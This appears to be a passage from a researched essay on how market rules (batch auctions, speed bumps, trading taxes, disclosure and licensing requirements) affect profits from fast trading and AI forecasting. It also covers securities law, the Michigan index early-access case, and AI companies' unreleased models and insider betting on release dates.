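A rival who undercuts this by offering a share at $101.20 loses 15 cents on average, so the market maker can keep charging too much. If one order arrives, the rival gains 20 cents. If two arrive, the auction accepts the offers at $101.20 and $101.50, and the rival sells a share worth $102 for $101.50. In continuous trading, market makers see the first order before they have to price the second share, and competition removes the markup.

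Eibelshäuser and Smetak conclude that continuous trading is cheaper than batch auctions when markets are busy and trading on private information is common compared with public news. These conditions might arise if many firms had good AI forecasts. In the model, batch auctions lose this disadvantage if traders can make their offers depend on how many shares others want to buy in the same auction, but that rule would be more complicated than the original proposal.

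### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

The best evidence comes from Taiwan, which switched from batch auctions to continuous trading in March 2020. Its stock exchange had cleared orders about every five seconds, and the exchange said it was the only major market to run such auctions throughout regular trading, according to the Taipei Times (2020). It expected continuous trading to be more efficient and to give traders more information before each trade. The switch came just after a sell-off had cut market value by $340 billion in two weeks.

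Because the pandemic was disrupting markets everywhere, Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared 100 large Taiwanese companies with similar companies in South Korea. They left out the worst months, comparing November 2019 to January 2020 with May to July 2020:

| Part of the bid-ask spread investors paid | Batches | Continuous | Change relative to South Korea |
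|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adverse selection | 4.7 basis points | 8.4 basis points | +36% |
| Market makers' other costs and profits | 17.7 basis points | 15.1 basis points | −11% |
| Total | 22.4 basis points | 23.5 basis points | +5% |

Adverse selection rose sharply, as the model of sniping predicts. Other costs fell, perhaps because market makers no longer had to hold shares until the next auction before reselling them. For the least traded third of the companies, the two effects left total costs unchanged. Continuous trading did not clearly make prices more accurate, since only one of four measures improved.

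Indriawan and colleagues think latency arbitrage probably explains why trading volume also rose by about 6%. But they lacked records of failed orders like those from London, so they could not count races. Taiwan taxes share sales at 0.3%, or 0.15% for market makers, so only fairly large price jumps can have been worth sniping. Other kinds of informed trading may explain part of the increase in adverse selection.

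Citadel Securities studied the same switch and reached the opposite conclusion. It reported narrower spreads, 18% less volatility and 15% more trading than Hong Kong's experience would predict. As a market maker, it has a stake in the answer, and some of its methods are weak. It used short-term price volatility as a stand-in for the spread, and it compared the year before the switch with the year after, a period that includes the worst of the pandemic sell-off. Citadel Securities got the 15% by subtracting Hong Kong's 80% rise in trading from Taiwan's 95% rise. Dividing Taiwan's growth by Hong Kong's (1.95/1.80) gives an increase of only 8%, close to Indriawan and colleagues' figure.

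Its finding about large orders is harder to dismiss. The number of shares on offer at the five best prices more than doubled, from about 600,000 to 1.3 million, while Hong Kong's order book barely changed. Indriawan and colleagues looked only at the best price, where they found a small, statistically weak decline. Both findings could be right if small trades became slightly more expensive while large ones became easier. The exchange also introduced new types of order on the same day, so neither study isolates the effect of ending the auctions.

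Taiwan's batches lasted five seconds, 50 times as long as the tenth of a second that Budish, Cramton and Shim suggest. Shorter batches could stop most sniping while letting market makers resell shares sooner. Some evidence for this comes from Taiwan, where the exchange cut the interval from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014. *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that market quality improved overall.

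Laboratory experiments also support batch auctions. In *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading*, Aldrich and López Vargas let participants pay for faster connections to a simulated exchange. Under batch auctions, they sniped less, spent less on speed and had lower trading costs than under continuous trading. This is the most direct evidence that batch auctions reduce spending on speed, although the participants were not professional firms with millions of dollars at stake.

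Europe already has auctions that last less than a second, but they run alongside continuous markets and handled only about 1.5% of trading in January 2019. *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints* (Zhang and Ibikunle, 2021) linked the growth of these auctions to lower adverse selection costs. The auctions grew when regulators restricted trading on private venues, and those restrictions made markets less liquid overall.

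Batches don't help if market makers can't update their quotes before each batch ends. Automated cryptocurrency pools on the Ethereum network trade in blocks of about 12 seconds, and their quotes change only when someone trades with them. Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?*, calculated that repricing every second would remove, on average, 84.5% of the price movement these pools are exposed to. In a stock market with batch auctions, a market maker can avoid this exposure by cancelling its quotes just before the batch ends.

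### Speed bumps

An exchange can also keep continuous trading and add an asymmetric speed bump, which VoxEU's *Asymmetric speed bumps* explains is a short delay that applies to some types of order but not others. If the exchange delays every message equally, the fastest firm still arrives first. It might instead delay everything except cancellations. In the sniping example, the market maker's cancellation would then go through at once while the five rivals' orders waited, so the market maker would win every race.

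A delay protects only market makers who react before it ends. In London, the most common victims of sniping were slower firms that rarely tried to cancel their orders in time. A delay of a millisecond would not protect them, and the fastest sniper would still get their shares at the old price. In a batch auction, snipers would have to bid against each other for those shares.

Asymmetric delays also make quotes less dependable. A market maker who sees a large order arriving at other exchanges can cancel its quotes before the rest of the order gets through the delay. The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced such a delay in 2015. *The Value of a Millisecond*, by Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf, found that the exchange's market makers avoided losses in this way while trading costs rose in the wider market.

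The main effect of a speed bump on forecasting firms may be that they keep more of their profit. *High-Frequency Trading and Market Performance* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2020) models traders who do research and fast traders who react to their orders. Faster trading narrows spreads because less information stays private, but it leaves researchers less time to profit, so they do less research. In the model, fast trading gives a worse combination of spreads and research than the market could otherwise achieve. Either batch auctions or a delay on everything except cancellations corrects this.

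A rule that lets firms keep more of the profit from their forecasts is useful if the research helps people outside the market make better decisions. Weller's evidence that algorithmic trading reduces the information in prices before earnings announcements suggests that this benefit could be real. But if firms already spend too much on forecasts, the rule would make them spend even more.

*On Market Design and Latency Arbitrage* (Kuhle, 2022) addresses a narrower problem. An investor who splits an order between New York and Chicago may reveal it in one city before it reaches the other. The paper proposes letting investors set the exact time at which both exchanges act on the order. Kuhle calculates that about 96% of such orders from Albany are now exposed to faster traders, and that setting the time 150 milliseconds ahead would protect more than 99%. The proposal would not protect market makers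 from public news.

*Libra* (Mavroudis, 2019) describes another matching rule, designed to resist technical tricks that undermine other fair-matching rules. A currency market used by about 900 firms tried it, and sniping declined. One of the rule's designers worked for Refinitiv, which runs currency-trading systems, so an independent test would be useful.

### Why exchanges keep continuous trading

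If batch auctions save investors money, an exchange that adopted them should attract business. Jagannathan notes that they have advantages, including less severe price crashes when batches last a minute. Because they have still not caught on, Jagannathan suspects that academic research may be missing something.

Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) argue in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that the way exchanges make money discourages them from ending the race for speed. Investors can trade the same American share on any of several exchanges, so competition has pushed the average trading fee down to about $0.0001 a share for each side of a trade. But only Nasdaq can sell a fast connection to Nasdaq. The three main exchange groups earned between $675 million and $790 million from fast data and connections in 2015, and by a conservative projection $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion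 in 2022. Ending the race would remove most of customers' reason to buy these services.

In the model, the first exchange to switch from continuous trading would do well, because investors would move to it and it could charge them for part of what they saved. But other exchanges could copy the new rule. Competition would then push trading fees back down, and all the exchanges would have lost their income from selling speed. An exchange that expects rivals to follow therefore has little reason to go first. In this prisoner's dilemma, the exchanges can protect their profits by keeping continuous trading, and investors pay for the resulting speed race.

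Taiwan's experience suggests a second reason for exchanges to avoid batch auctions. Exchanges earn fees on trading volume, and volume rose in Taiwan after the auctions ended. When the American operator Cboe won approval for batch auctions in 2021, it planned to run them alongside continuous trading on one of its smaller exchanges.

Regulators could require every exchange to switch to batch auctions, but Budish, Lee and Shim think a smaller push might be enough. For example, regulators could temporarily stop rivals from copying the first exchange to switch, or reduce the cost and risk of starting a new exchange. This approach would help only with the race for speed, because it relies on batch auctions attracting customers by saving investors money. An exchange could not attract customers in the same way by promising to stop a rival firm from making better forecasts.

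### Taxes on trading

A tax on every trade could discourage short-term forecasting as well as sniping. In 1978 the economist James Tobin proposed a tax on currency trades to slow short-term speculation. In *On the Efficiency of the Financial System* (1984), he complained more generally that finance was attracting talented people into work that paid far more than it was worth to society.

Joseph Stiglitz made a similar argument for taxing share trades in *Using Tax Policy to Curb Speculative Short-Term Trading* (1989). He imagined a $100 bill falling beside each student in a class. If they all waited until the end of class, each could pick up one bill. But nobody can trust the others to wait, so they all grab their bills immediately and interrupt the class. They get the same money but learn less. Spending to learn news before other traders do can be wasteful for the same reason.

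A tax falls most heavily on people who trade often for small gains. At Taiwan's rate of 0.3% on sales, the trader in the earlier example, who made 0.1% a day from next-day forecasts, would lose 0.2% a day. A trader who waited a year for a 10% correction would still make about 9.7%. The tax would therefore push firms towards the longer-term forecasts that are more likely to help people outside the market.

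However, a transaction tax would barely reduce the profit from a forecast that earns a lot on a single trade. In the crop-failure example, a 0.3% tax on the $6 million wheat sale would take only $18,000 of the trader's $1 million profit, even when the forecast came too late to help farmers.

The tax would also fall on farmers, pension funds and others who trade for good reasons. In the sniping example, investors paid one cent a share to cover market makers' losses. Even a 0.1% tax would cost them ten cents on a $100 share, ten times what they paid because of sniping. The tax payment is a transfer to the government, but society loses the value of any trades the tax deters.

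Governments often exempt market makers from trading taxes to keep spreads from widening, but fast trading firms may qualify too. Britain charges 0.5% on most share purchases and exempts recognised intermediaries. The races that Aquilina and colleagues counted in London took place while this tax was in force.

France's tax, introduced in August 2012, had a similar gap. It charged 0.2% on purchases of shares in French companies worth more than €1 billion, but exempted market makers. It also applied only to a buyer's net purchases each day, so someone who bought shares in the morning and sold them in the afternoon paid nothing.

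In *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity* (2017), Colliard and Hoffmann found no sign that the French tax improved the market by driving out harmful traders. Trading fell, which made shares harder to trade, and long-term investors came to hold more of them. Most high-speed trading was not taxed, so the study is weak evidence about how a broader tax would affect the speed race. It is better evidence about trading on forecasts that take days to pay off. It suggests that a tax lengthens holding periods, but at some cost to other investors.

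### Which advantages each rule reaches

| Advantage | Batch auctions | Delay on all orders except cancellations | Transaction tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacting to public news microseconds sooner | Remove nearly all of it | Protects market makers who react quickly | Removes most of it, unless fast firms are exempt |
| Analysing a public report seconds sooner | Remove some of it, if batches last several seconds | Helps only if the delay lasts seconds | Stops trades with small gains |
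| Having the same forecast as several rivals | Make them compete on price instead of speed | Leaves the race between them in place | Stops trades with small gains |
| Having a better forecast than anyone else for hours or months | No reduction, and possibly more profit | No reduction, and possibly more profit | Takes a small part of large gains |

These rules do little about the advantage that exclusive access to a powerful AI system would create. A tax on trading profits would take more from the system's owner, but might not slow an arms race. In the standard contest model, ten firms together spend 90 competing for a prize of 100. If they can deduct their AI spending from taxable profits, a 30% tax reduces their gains and costs by the same proportion, so they still spend 90. If they can't deduct it, the prize is worth only 70 to them and they spend 63, but the tax also discourages forecasts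 that would have been worth their cost. Narrowing the advantage would require rules on who can see the forecasts or use the system.

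## Disclosure and shared access to forecasts

Publishing a private fact ends its value to traders, but an investor who publishes a forecast can still make another. In Shimao's example, one investor learns privately of a supplier's strong orders and loses the advantage once the supplier announces them. The other uses AI to find a pattern in reports that are already public, so there is no fact left to announce. Even if that investor had to publish today's forecast, the same model could produce a new one tomorrow.

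Securities law draws a similar line. It restricts trading on some secrets but lets people profit from being good at working things out.

### Secrets and skill in securities law

In the 1970s, Chiarella worked for a New York printer that handled takeover announcements. The documents left out the companies' real names until the final night, but he worked out the targets from other details, bought their shares and made slightly more than $30,000 in 14 months. A jury convicted him of fraud. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980) because he owed no duty to the people who sold him the shares. The justices rejected a lower court's reasoning that the law gives investors equal access to information, writing that "not every instance of financial unfairness constitutes fraudulent activity".

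They left open whether he had wronged the companies whose documents he was handling. American courts later accepted that kind of claim, so a printer who did the same today would probably lose, though the case would still depend on whether he had broken a duty to somebody.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983) applied this reasoning to an analyst. A former officer of Equity Funding, an insurance company, told Raymond Dirks that the company had vastly overstated its assets. Dirks investigated and told his clients, five of whom sold more than $16 million of its securities. The share price fell from $26 to less than $15 in two weeks, and the fraud became public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) censured Dirks for passing on inside information, but the Court reversed the censure. His sources had exposed the fraud without seeking any personal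 benefit, so they had broken no duty by telling him, and without such a breach he had no duty to keep the information to himself. The Court also worried that a stricter rule would discourage analysts from looking for information.

A firm that runs an AI model on public records does not break any such duty, however large its advantage. It could do so if an employee fed the model a client's confidential documents.

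Companies face a stricter rule, the SEC's Regulation FD, adopted in 2000, which bars them from giving important news to favoured investors first. A company that deliberately tells a fund manager its unpublished earnings must tell the public at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company has 24 hours or until the New York Stock Exchange next opens, whichever is later. The rule was still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*.

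The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000) explains that the rule targets advantages that come from access to insiders rather than from "skill, acumen, or diligence". A company may still give an analyst a detail that completes an important "mosaic" of facts, as long as a reasonable investor would not consider the detail important by itself.

AI could make this exception much larger. A person can combine perhaps a few dozen minor details about a company, while a model can combine thousands, including some that no reasonable investor would notice. A company could then give a favoured fund a lot of help without telling it anything the rule covers.

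The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014) comes closer to the principle of equal access. It is meant to put investors "on an equal footing". It bans trading by anyone who knows, or should know, that they have inside information, which is precise, unpublished information that would probably have a significant effect on prices. Prosecutors don't have to show that the trader broke a duty.

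European law does not treat research based on public data as inside information merely because it is valuable. But if the market routinely waits for a forecaster's publications and prices respond to them, the next forecast may count as inside information until it is published. A famous forecaster might therefore have to publish its AI model's predictions before trading on them, while a little-known firm could trade without publishing.

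### Two seconds of early access

The University of Michigan surveys American households and publishes an index of consumer sentiment that can move share prices. From 2007 the news company Thomson Reuters paid the university at least $1 million a year for the exclusive right to distribute it. About a dozen high-speed trading firms, each paying more than $6,000 a month, received the index at 9:54:58, two seconds before anyone else could. Regulation FD did not apply, because it covers only companies disclosing information about themselves or their securities.

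In *Early peek advantage?*, Hu, Pan and Wang (2017) studied trading in S&P 500 futures around 54 of these releases between January 2009 and June 2013. Volume jumped from a normal 87 contracts a second to 2,855 in the first second of early access. On average, bad news lowered the price by 10.4 basis points and good news raised it by 6.9, with more than 85% of the change in the first 200 milliseconds. Prices did not clearly move further in the second before the public release or the ten seconds after it. Investors who waited for the public number therefore traded at a price that already reflected it.

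Thomson Reuters ended early access in July 2013, under pressure from New York's attorney general. Hu and colleagues then compared the Michigan index with a survey of service companies and other non-manufacturers that everyone had always received at the same time. The table shows how far a typical surprise (one standard deviation) moved the futures price, in basis points:

| Period and index | First second | Next four seconds |
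|---|---:|---:|
| Early access: Michigan index | 8.26 | −0.44 |
| Early access: non-manufacturing survey | 8.45 | 3.07 |
| Afterwards: Michigan index | 1.51 | 0.87 |
| Afterwards: non-manufacturing survey | 1.34 | 1.19 |

When fast traders had early access to the Michigan index, the price finished adjusting to it within a second. After early access ended, more than a third of the price change over the first five seconds came after the first second. Hu and colleagues conclude that early access made prices adjust faster and reduced fast traders' advantage over everyone else, because fast traders competed the profit away among themselves before the public release.

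The evidence for faster adjustment is weaker than this suggests. After early access ended, the later price response to the Michigan index grew by 3.19 basis points relative to the response to the non-manufacturing survey. But 1.88 of those points came from a decline in the later response to the non-manufacturing survey, whose release had not changed. The market was also calmer in the second period, and prices reacted much less to both surveys.

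The claim that ordinary investors lost nothing assumes they knew to stay out of the market for those two seconds. Many learned of the arrangement only from news reports in June 2013. A market maker with a standing offer would also have had to cancel it before each release.

*Tiered Information Disclosure* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used data that identify high-speed firms and found that those accepting other traders' offers made substantial profits during the early access. It estimated a cumulative profit of up to $2.5 million for 26 firms. This is probably too high for shares alone, because the estimate appears to scale up the $41,637 profit from a sample of 118 stocks by the number of stocks in the market, although 40 large companies produced more than 97% of that profit. However, the estimate leaves out futures.

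Seeing a survey two seconds early has no obvious use outside the market, so the faster price adjustment was worth little to society even if early access caused it. The number of subscribers is more relevant to forecasting. A dozen firms with the same figure had to trade at once, but a single subscriber could have bought more slowly, as the sole owner of a forecast can.

### Publishing the forecasts

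A rule requiring firms to publish their forecasts before trading on them would reduce both waste and concentration. In the crop-failure example, wheat would go to $6 as soon as the forecast came out, so the trader could not take $1 million from the people selling at $5. Rivals would have no reason to spend $300,000 each on copies of a forecast they could read for free. Farmers would also get the forecast directly instead of inferring it from a price.

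The objection follows from Grossman and Stiglitz's argument that traders must earn enough from research to cover its cost. If the trader earns nothing from the forecast, nobody will spend $300,000 to make it. That saves society $300,000 if farmers couldn't have replanted in response. If they could have replanted and gained $2 million, society loses $1.7 million, which is the gain minus the cost of the forecast.

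One compromise is to let the firm trade first and publish its forecast soon afterwards. The firm keeps its $1 million, which preserves the incentive to forecast, and farmers may still receive the forecast in time. However, this does not reduce concentration, and it gives the firm a reason to exaggerate, since it profits if other people overreact.

The other reply to Grossman and Stiglitz is that somebody can pay for useful forecasts directly. If a farmers' association pays the $300,000, its members gain $2 million from replanting, and the forecaster doesn't need to take anything from other traders. The association can also reward accuracy. Suppose it pays $2 million times the amount by which the Brier score falls below 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, and the forecaster owes money if the score is higher. A forecaster who believes the crop has a 90% chance of failing then expects to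 earn the most by saying so, at $320,000, compared with $300,000 for claiming to be certain.

A $320,000 reward won't attract a firm that could make $1 million by keeping the forecast secret. Direct payment works better for forecasts with little trading value, or for forecasters without much capital. The buyer could also require the forecaster not to trade.

The Michigan index shows that releasing information to everyone at the same time need not stop its production. Before 2007, about 150 subscribers each paid the university thousands of dollars a year and heard the results together on a conference call. After early access ended, Bloomberg took over distribution from January 2015, and everyone received the number at 10:00. The university was still publishing the index in 2016, when the study by Hu and colleagues ended. However, a company deciding whether to develop an expensive new model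 might be more sensitive to lost profits than a university with a long-running survey.

AI makes direct payment more practical by making forecasts cheaper. At the $8 per forecast FutureSearch charged Alexander, $300,000 would buy 37,500 forecasts, including many on public questions that no trader would pay to answer. But the buyer has to know what to ask. Nobody would have thought to commission Dirks's investigation of Equity Funding, whereas the hope of trading profits can lead people to look for problems nobody else suspects.

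Firms could evade a rule requiring them to publish forecasts by publishing a weak model's forecasts and trading on a better one's. A regulator might catch the most obvious cases by comparing forecasts with trades, since a firm that publishes a 60% probability shouldn't bet as though it were 90%. But firms also trade to reduce risk or serve customers, so a mismatch would be weak evidence of evasion. A firm that updates its forecast every minute could also publish its 9:00 forecast and trade on its 9:01 forecast.

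Published forecasts can also change the events they describe. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, gives the example of Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump in June 2024. By the next day, the probability on the prediction market Polymarket that Biden would drop out had risen from about 19% to roughly 50%. Donors and party officials then had to respond to that number as well as to the debate. Nechepurenko adds that evidence of such effects on voters is mixed, and that the most visible platform in 2024 was also the least accurate. The danger is clearer for a bank, because a trusted forecast that it will fail could start the withdrawals that make it fail.

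### Sharing the model

A company could release its model for anyone to run instead of publishing each forecast. This reduces concentration more reliably, because people can ask their own questions and rivals don't have to pay to develop an equivalent system. But firms running the same model on the same reports would race to trade first, unless exchanges also adopted batch auctions. Everyone who relies on the model would also be exposed to the same mistakes.

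Licensing preserves some of the reward for developing the model, but the owner would normally prefer to sell few licences. In the earlier example of a share priced at $100 but worth $112, informed firms' total profit falls from $36,000 with one firm to $11,000 with eleven. Since licensees won't pay more than they expect to earn, the owner can charge the most for an exclusive licence. Eleven licences might be better for society, because the price would then be more accurate.

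A regulator could require the owner to offer more licences, but the cost of the model limits how many the owner can sell. If each forecast costs $10,000 to produce, eleven licences can bring in just enough to cover it. If it costs $15,000, eleven licences can't cover it, but five could, because they would bring in up to $20,000. This assumes that all the licensees trade the same share. Firms that use the model in different markets take less profit from one another, so the owner could sell more licences and still cover its costs.

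A company can comply with a sharing rule and still keep its forecasting advantage. For example, it could release the model without its scaffolding and stay months ahead. It could also withhold private data, charge a prohibitive fee, or license last year's model while trading with this year's.

### Making early users wait

Another option is to let some people see a forecast early but make them wait to trade until everyone else has it. Under such a rule, nobody would have paid to receive the Michigan index two seconds early. The rule reduces waste and concentration when the advantage comes from a short head start.

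A fixed delay has less effect on longer-range forecasts. A one-day delay removes the whole advantage of a forecast with a one-day lead, but leaves 89 days of a 90-day lead. This is a point in favour of the delay, because it would barely reduce the incentive to produce forecasts months ahead, which are more likely to help people outside the market.

Keeping the forecast secret during the delay does harm, because prices stay wrong for longer and farmers with one day left to replant hear too late. Publishing it at the start of the delay is therefore better, although that brings back the problem of how to pay for the forecast.

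It is also hard to say when the period set by the rule should start. A firm that runs its model continuously has no single moment of discovery, and an analyst can claim to have reached the same conclusion without the model. Traders can also buy related assets instead, so the rule would need to cover those, as European Union law does for derivatives linked to a share. EU law also treats cancelling an existing order because of inside information as using that information. But regulators can't detect when a trader drops a plan to place an order, so early users of a forecast could still avoid losses.

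### Telling the regulator

Firms could report their use of AI to regulators without telling competitors. This wouldn't directly reduce waste or concentration, but it could show how serious both problems are. The best estimate of the cost of the speed race exists because Britain's Financial Conduct Authority forced the London Stock Exchange to hand over its messages. Regulators could use similar powers to find out how much firms spend on forecasting as a share of their trading profits, whether firms with older models are falling behind, and whether many firms depend on the same supplier.

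Reporting to regulators has little effect on the incentive to forecast as long as the reports stay confidential. Since 2018 the EU has required firms that trade by algorithm to notify their regulators, which can demand a description of their strategies. India's securities regulator began collecting quarterly reports from brokers on their AI systems in 2019. The obvious ways to evade these rules are to describe a model so vaguely that the report is useless, or to run it through an affiliate in another country.

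In 2025 financial regulators mostly addressed risks of AI other than private forecasting advantages. India's regulator decided that anyone offering retail investors a trading algorithm with hidden logic must register as a research analyst and keep a research report on the algorithm. In June the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal that would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate conflicts of interest, or neutralise their effects, when using predictive technology in dealing with investors. The proposal would not have limited what a firm could earn by trading for itself with a better model.

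In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and make a market shock worse. It planned to monitor this risk, and knowing which models firms use would help. But a trading firm that rents its model can report only what the supplier has told it, and the supplier may not have said whether it has a better model.

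## Unreleased models inside AI companies

AI companies use their newest models before anyone else can, and they could profit from this in financial markets because those models may forecast better than any that traders can rent. Employees also know about coming products that will move share prices, and companies can decide which customers get a model early. So far there are signs that employees have profited from inside knowledge, but little evidence that anyone has profited from the forecasts or from early access.

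### From internal use to release

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let its staff start using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour safety review. It announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, according to its *System Card* (2026). Until then, Anthropic's most recent risk report had covered no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, which is considerably weaker.

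Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale, mainly because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. In August, the company's next risk report mentioned an internal "Model 2" that appeared to be stronger. Anthropic had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether some internal models could ever be released.

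Governments can also lengthen the interval before a model's release. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that in June the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, after a similar directive had forced Anthropic to suspend access to models including Fable 5. A company can use its model privately during a delay, whether the reason is safety or profit.

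### Forecasts from a model nobody else has

Nobody outside these companies knows how well their unreleased models forecast. The capability tests in the Mythos Preview system card cover coding, mathematics, science and web research, but not forecasting. At the pace of improvement in Metaculus's tournaments, 42 days of progress would raise the probability a model gives to the actual outcome from 50% to only about 50.6%. But Mythos Preview was a bigger step than usual, and a model kept private for a year could have a much larger lead.

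A model's general ability may not help much with short-term trading. Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI* argues that Jane Street and Hudson River Trading train their own models because even Mythos cannot turn years of market data into a useful two-minute price prediction. A general model is more likely to help with reading company filings, or with trading in markets too small to justify a trader's salary. In *how the ai labs make profit maybe eventually*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a former quantitative trader imagines spending $20 on computing to trade in neglected Chilean markets. If a market has $10,000 of trading a day and the model earns 1% of that, it makes $100.

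One unreleased model seems to have traded with real money. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) reports that a "mystery model" entered the Alpha Arena contests that began in November 2025 with $320,000 at stake. Gairola (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading*, identified it as Grok 4.20, which Musk's company xAI had not yet released when the contests began. It reportedly turned $10,000 into about $11,060.

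The identification comes from an X account called X Freeze, not from the organizers, but Musk shared the post and joked that he now saw "a way to pay for all those GPUs". X Freeze also claimed that no other model made a profit. This seems to conflict with Bloomberg's count of six profitable results out of 32, since Grok held only four of the top six places. X Freeze may have meant that Grok was the only model to make money across all four contests combined. A small public contest is not evidence that xAI runs a trading business.

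No AI laboratory is publicly known to have traded for its own profit using an unreleased model. The LessWrong essay repeats a rumour that Safe Superintelligence, a secretive AI startup, does so. The author has heard the rumour many times but cites only a post on X as a source.

### Betting on the next release

The clearest suspected cases of people profiting from inside knowledge involve small sums. In December 2025, a handful of accounts on Polymarket bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, according to The Information. The bettors may have been lucky or followed public rumours.

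In February 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets (Gizmodo, *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*). OpenAI has not named the person or described the bets. Analysts had also noticed clusters of bets before the launches of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's web browser (VCPost, *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading*, 2026).

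At Google, suspicion fell on a Polymarket user called AlphaRacoon, who reportedly won 22 of 23 bets on Google's search rankings and made more than $1 million in a day. A Meta engineer quoted in Card Player said the same user had earlier made over $150,000 betting on the release of Gemini 3.0. If each of the 23 bets had been a coin toss, the chance of winning at least 22 would have been about 1 in 350,000. But if each outcome the user backed had been 90% likely, the chance would have been about 32%, so the win rate means little without the odds of each bet.

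Prosecutors have since charged a Google security engineer with making more than $1 million from Polymarket bets based on inside search data, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026). The case is about search data, so even a conviction would not show that anyone cheated on the Gemini bets.

Trading shares could be much more profitable than betting on Polymarket. Axios' *We've been warned* (2026) attributes a $2 trillion fall in the value of software companies to investors realizing what new AI models could do. One reader of the LessWrong essay recalled that IBM's shares fell sharply in February 2026 after Anthropic hinted at a product to convert programs written in COBOL, an old programming language. If an announcement cut a company's share price by 10%, someone who had bet $100 million against the shares would make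 $10 million, nearly 800 times what the four Polymarket accounts made.

An employee who used the company's product plan to bet on a competitor's shares would be misusing the employer's secrets. The company itself may be allowed to place the same bet, because under American law it owes no duty to the competitor's shareholders and the plan is its own. European law might treat the plan as inside information about the competitor.

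The Chinese AI company DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, so it could have faced this temptation. In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. Some investors wondered whether High-Flyer had bet against Nvidia, but no public evidence shows that it did.

### Banks with early access

Several of the world's largest trading banks were able to get Mythos Preview when most companies could not. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the launch partners of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a programme for finding and fixing software flaws. A source quoted in teiss' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* said Bank of America had also been part of it from the start.

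Within a week of the announcement, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley were testing the model too, according to Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Morgan Stanley's chief executive later confirmed this on an earnings call. On 16 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to extend access to British financial institutions.

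Anthropic's terms restricted the model to cybersecurity, and it offered up to $100 million of free usage across all participants, so officially the banks did not buy a forecasting advantage. But a bank that discovers a serious flaw in another company's software also learns something that could hurt that company's shares. Confidentiality terms make it risky to trade on the discovery and can also stop the bank from warning others. Anthropic later relaxed its terms so that JPMorgan could share findings with smaller banks, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*.

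OpenAI has also restricted releases. It planned to give GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, The Information reported, and in September it limited the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). There is no sign that either company has sold a trading firm early access for forecasting, but both have shown that they can decide which large firms get a model first. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* calls this a new form of power and argues that nobody has settled who should hold it.

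### When trading beats selling

As an illustration, suppose an AI company trades $10 billion with an unreleased model that adds 10 percentage points to its annual return. In six months it makes

$10 billion × 10% × ½ = $0.5 billion

before paying for staff and computing. The capital is realistic, since Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. The 10% is an assumption, and it might not hold for $10 billion, because large orders move prices.

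Another commenter on the LessWrong essay, writing in spring 2026, put Anthropic's revenue at $44 billion a year and its gross profit, after the cost of running models for customers, at about $22 billion. The essay's author guessed that a better model might let a company charge 20% more. If every customer paid the increase, that would bring in an extra $4.4 billion over six months:

| Use of a new model for six months | Gain |
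|---|---:|
| Trade $10 billion with a 10% annual advantage | $0.5 billion |
| Trade $10 billion at Medallion's average return before fees, 66% a year | $3.3 billion |
| Release it and charge all customers 20% more | $4.4 billion |

On these figures, selling wins even if the company trades as well as the most successful fund in history. More generally, let K be the money it trades, a its annual advantage, R its annual revenue, m the gross profit on each dollar of revenue, and g the proportion by which the new model would raise sales. Keeping the model private to trade pays only if

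Ka > mgR

With K at $10 billion, a at 10%, m at one half and R at $44 billion, g has to be below about 4.5%. The length of the delay doesn't matter, because both sides grow with it.

Keeping a model private to trade with it makes more sense if the company can't release it anyway. Nobody pays for Model 2, so any trading profit would be extra income. The same is true in the weeks between internal use and a planned launch, when the company could trade with the new model and keep selling the old one. Trading would also become more attractive if downloadable models pushed AI prices so low that better models no longer raised sales.

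The cost of computing power limits these bonuses. The same commenter estimated that a gigawatt of capacity costs $12–15 billion a year, so a trading operation that makes $1 billion a year would lose money if it used more than about 67 to 83 megawatts. Jane Street is considering data centres larger than that, although it has far more trading revenue to pay for them. An AI company could also lose customers by trading. If banks and hedge funds that bring in 4.5% of its revenue left because their supplier had become a competitor, the lost gross profit would cancel out the trading gains.

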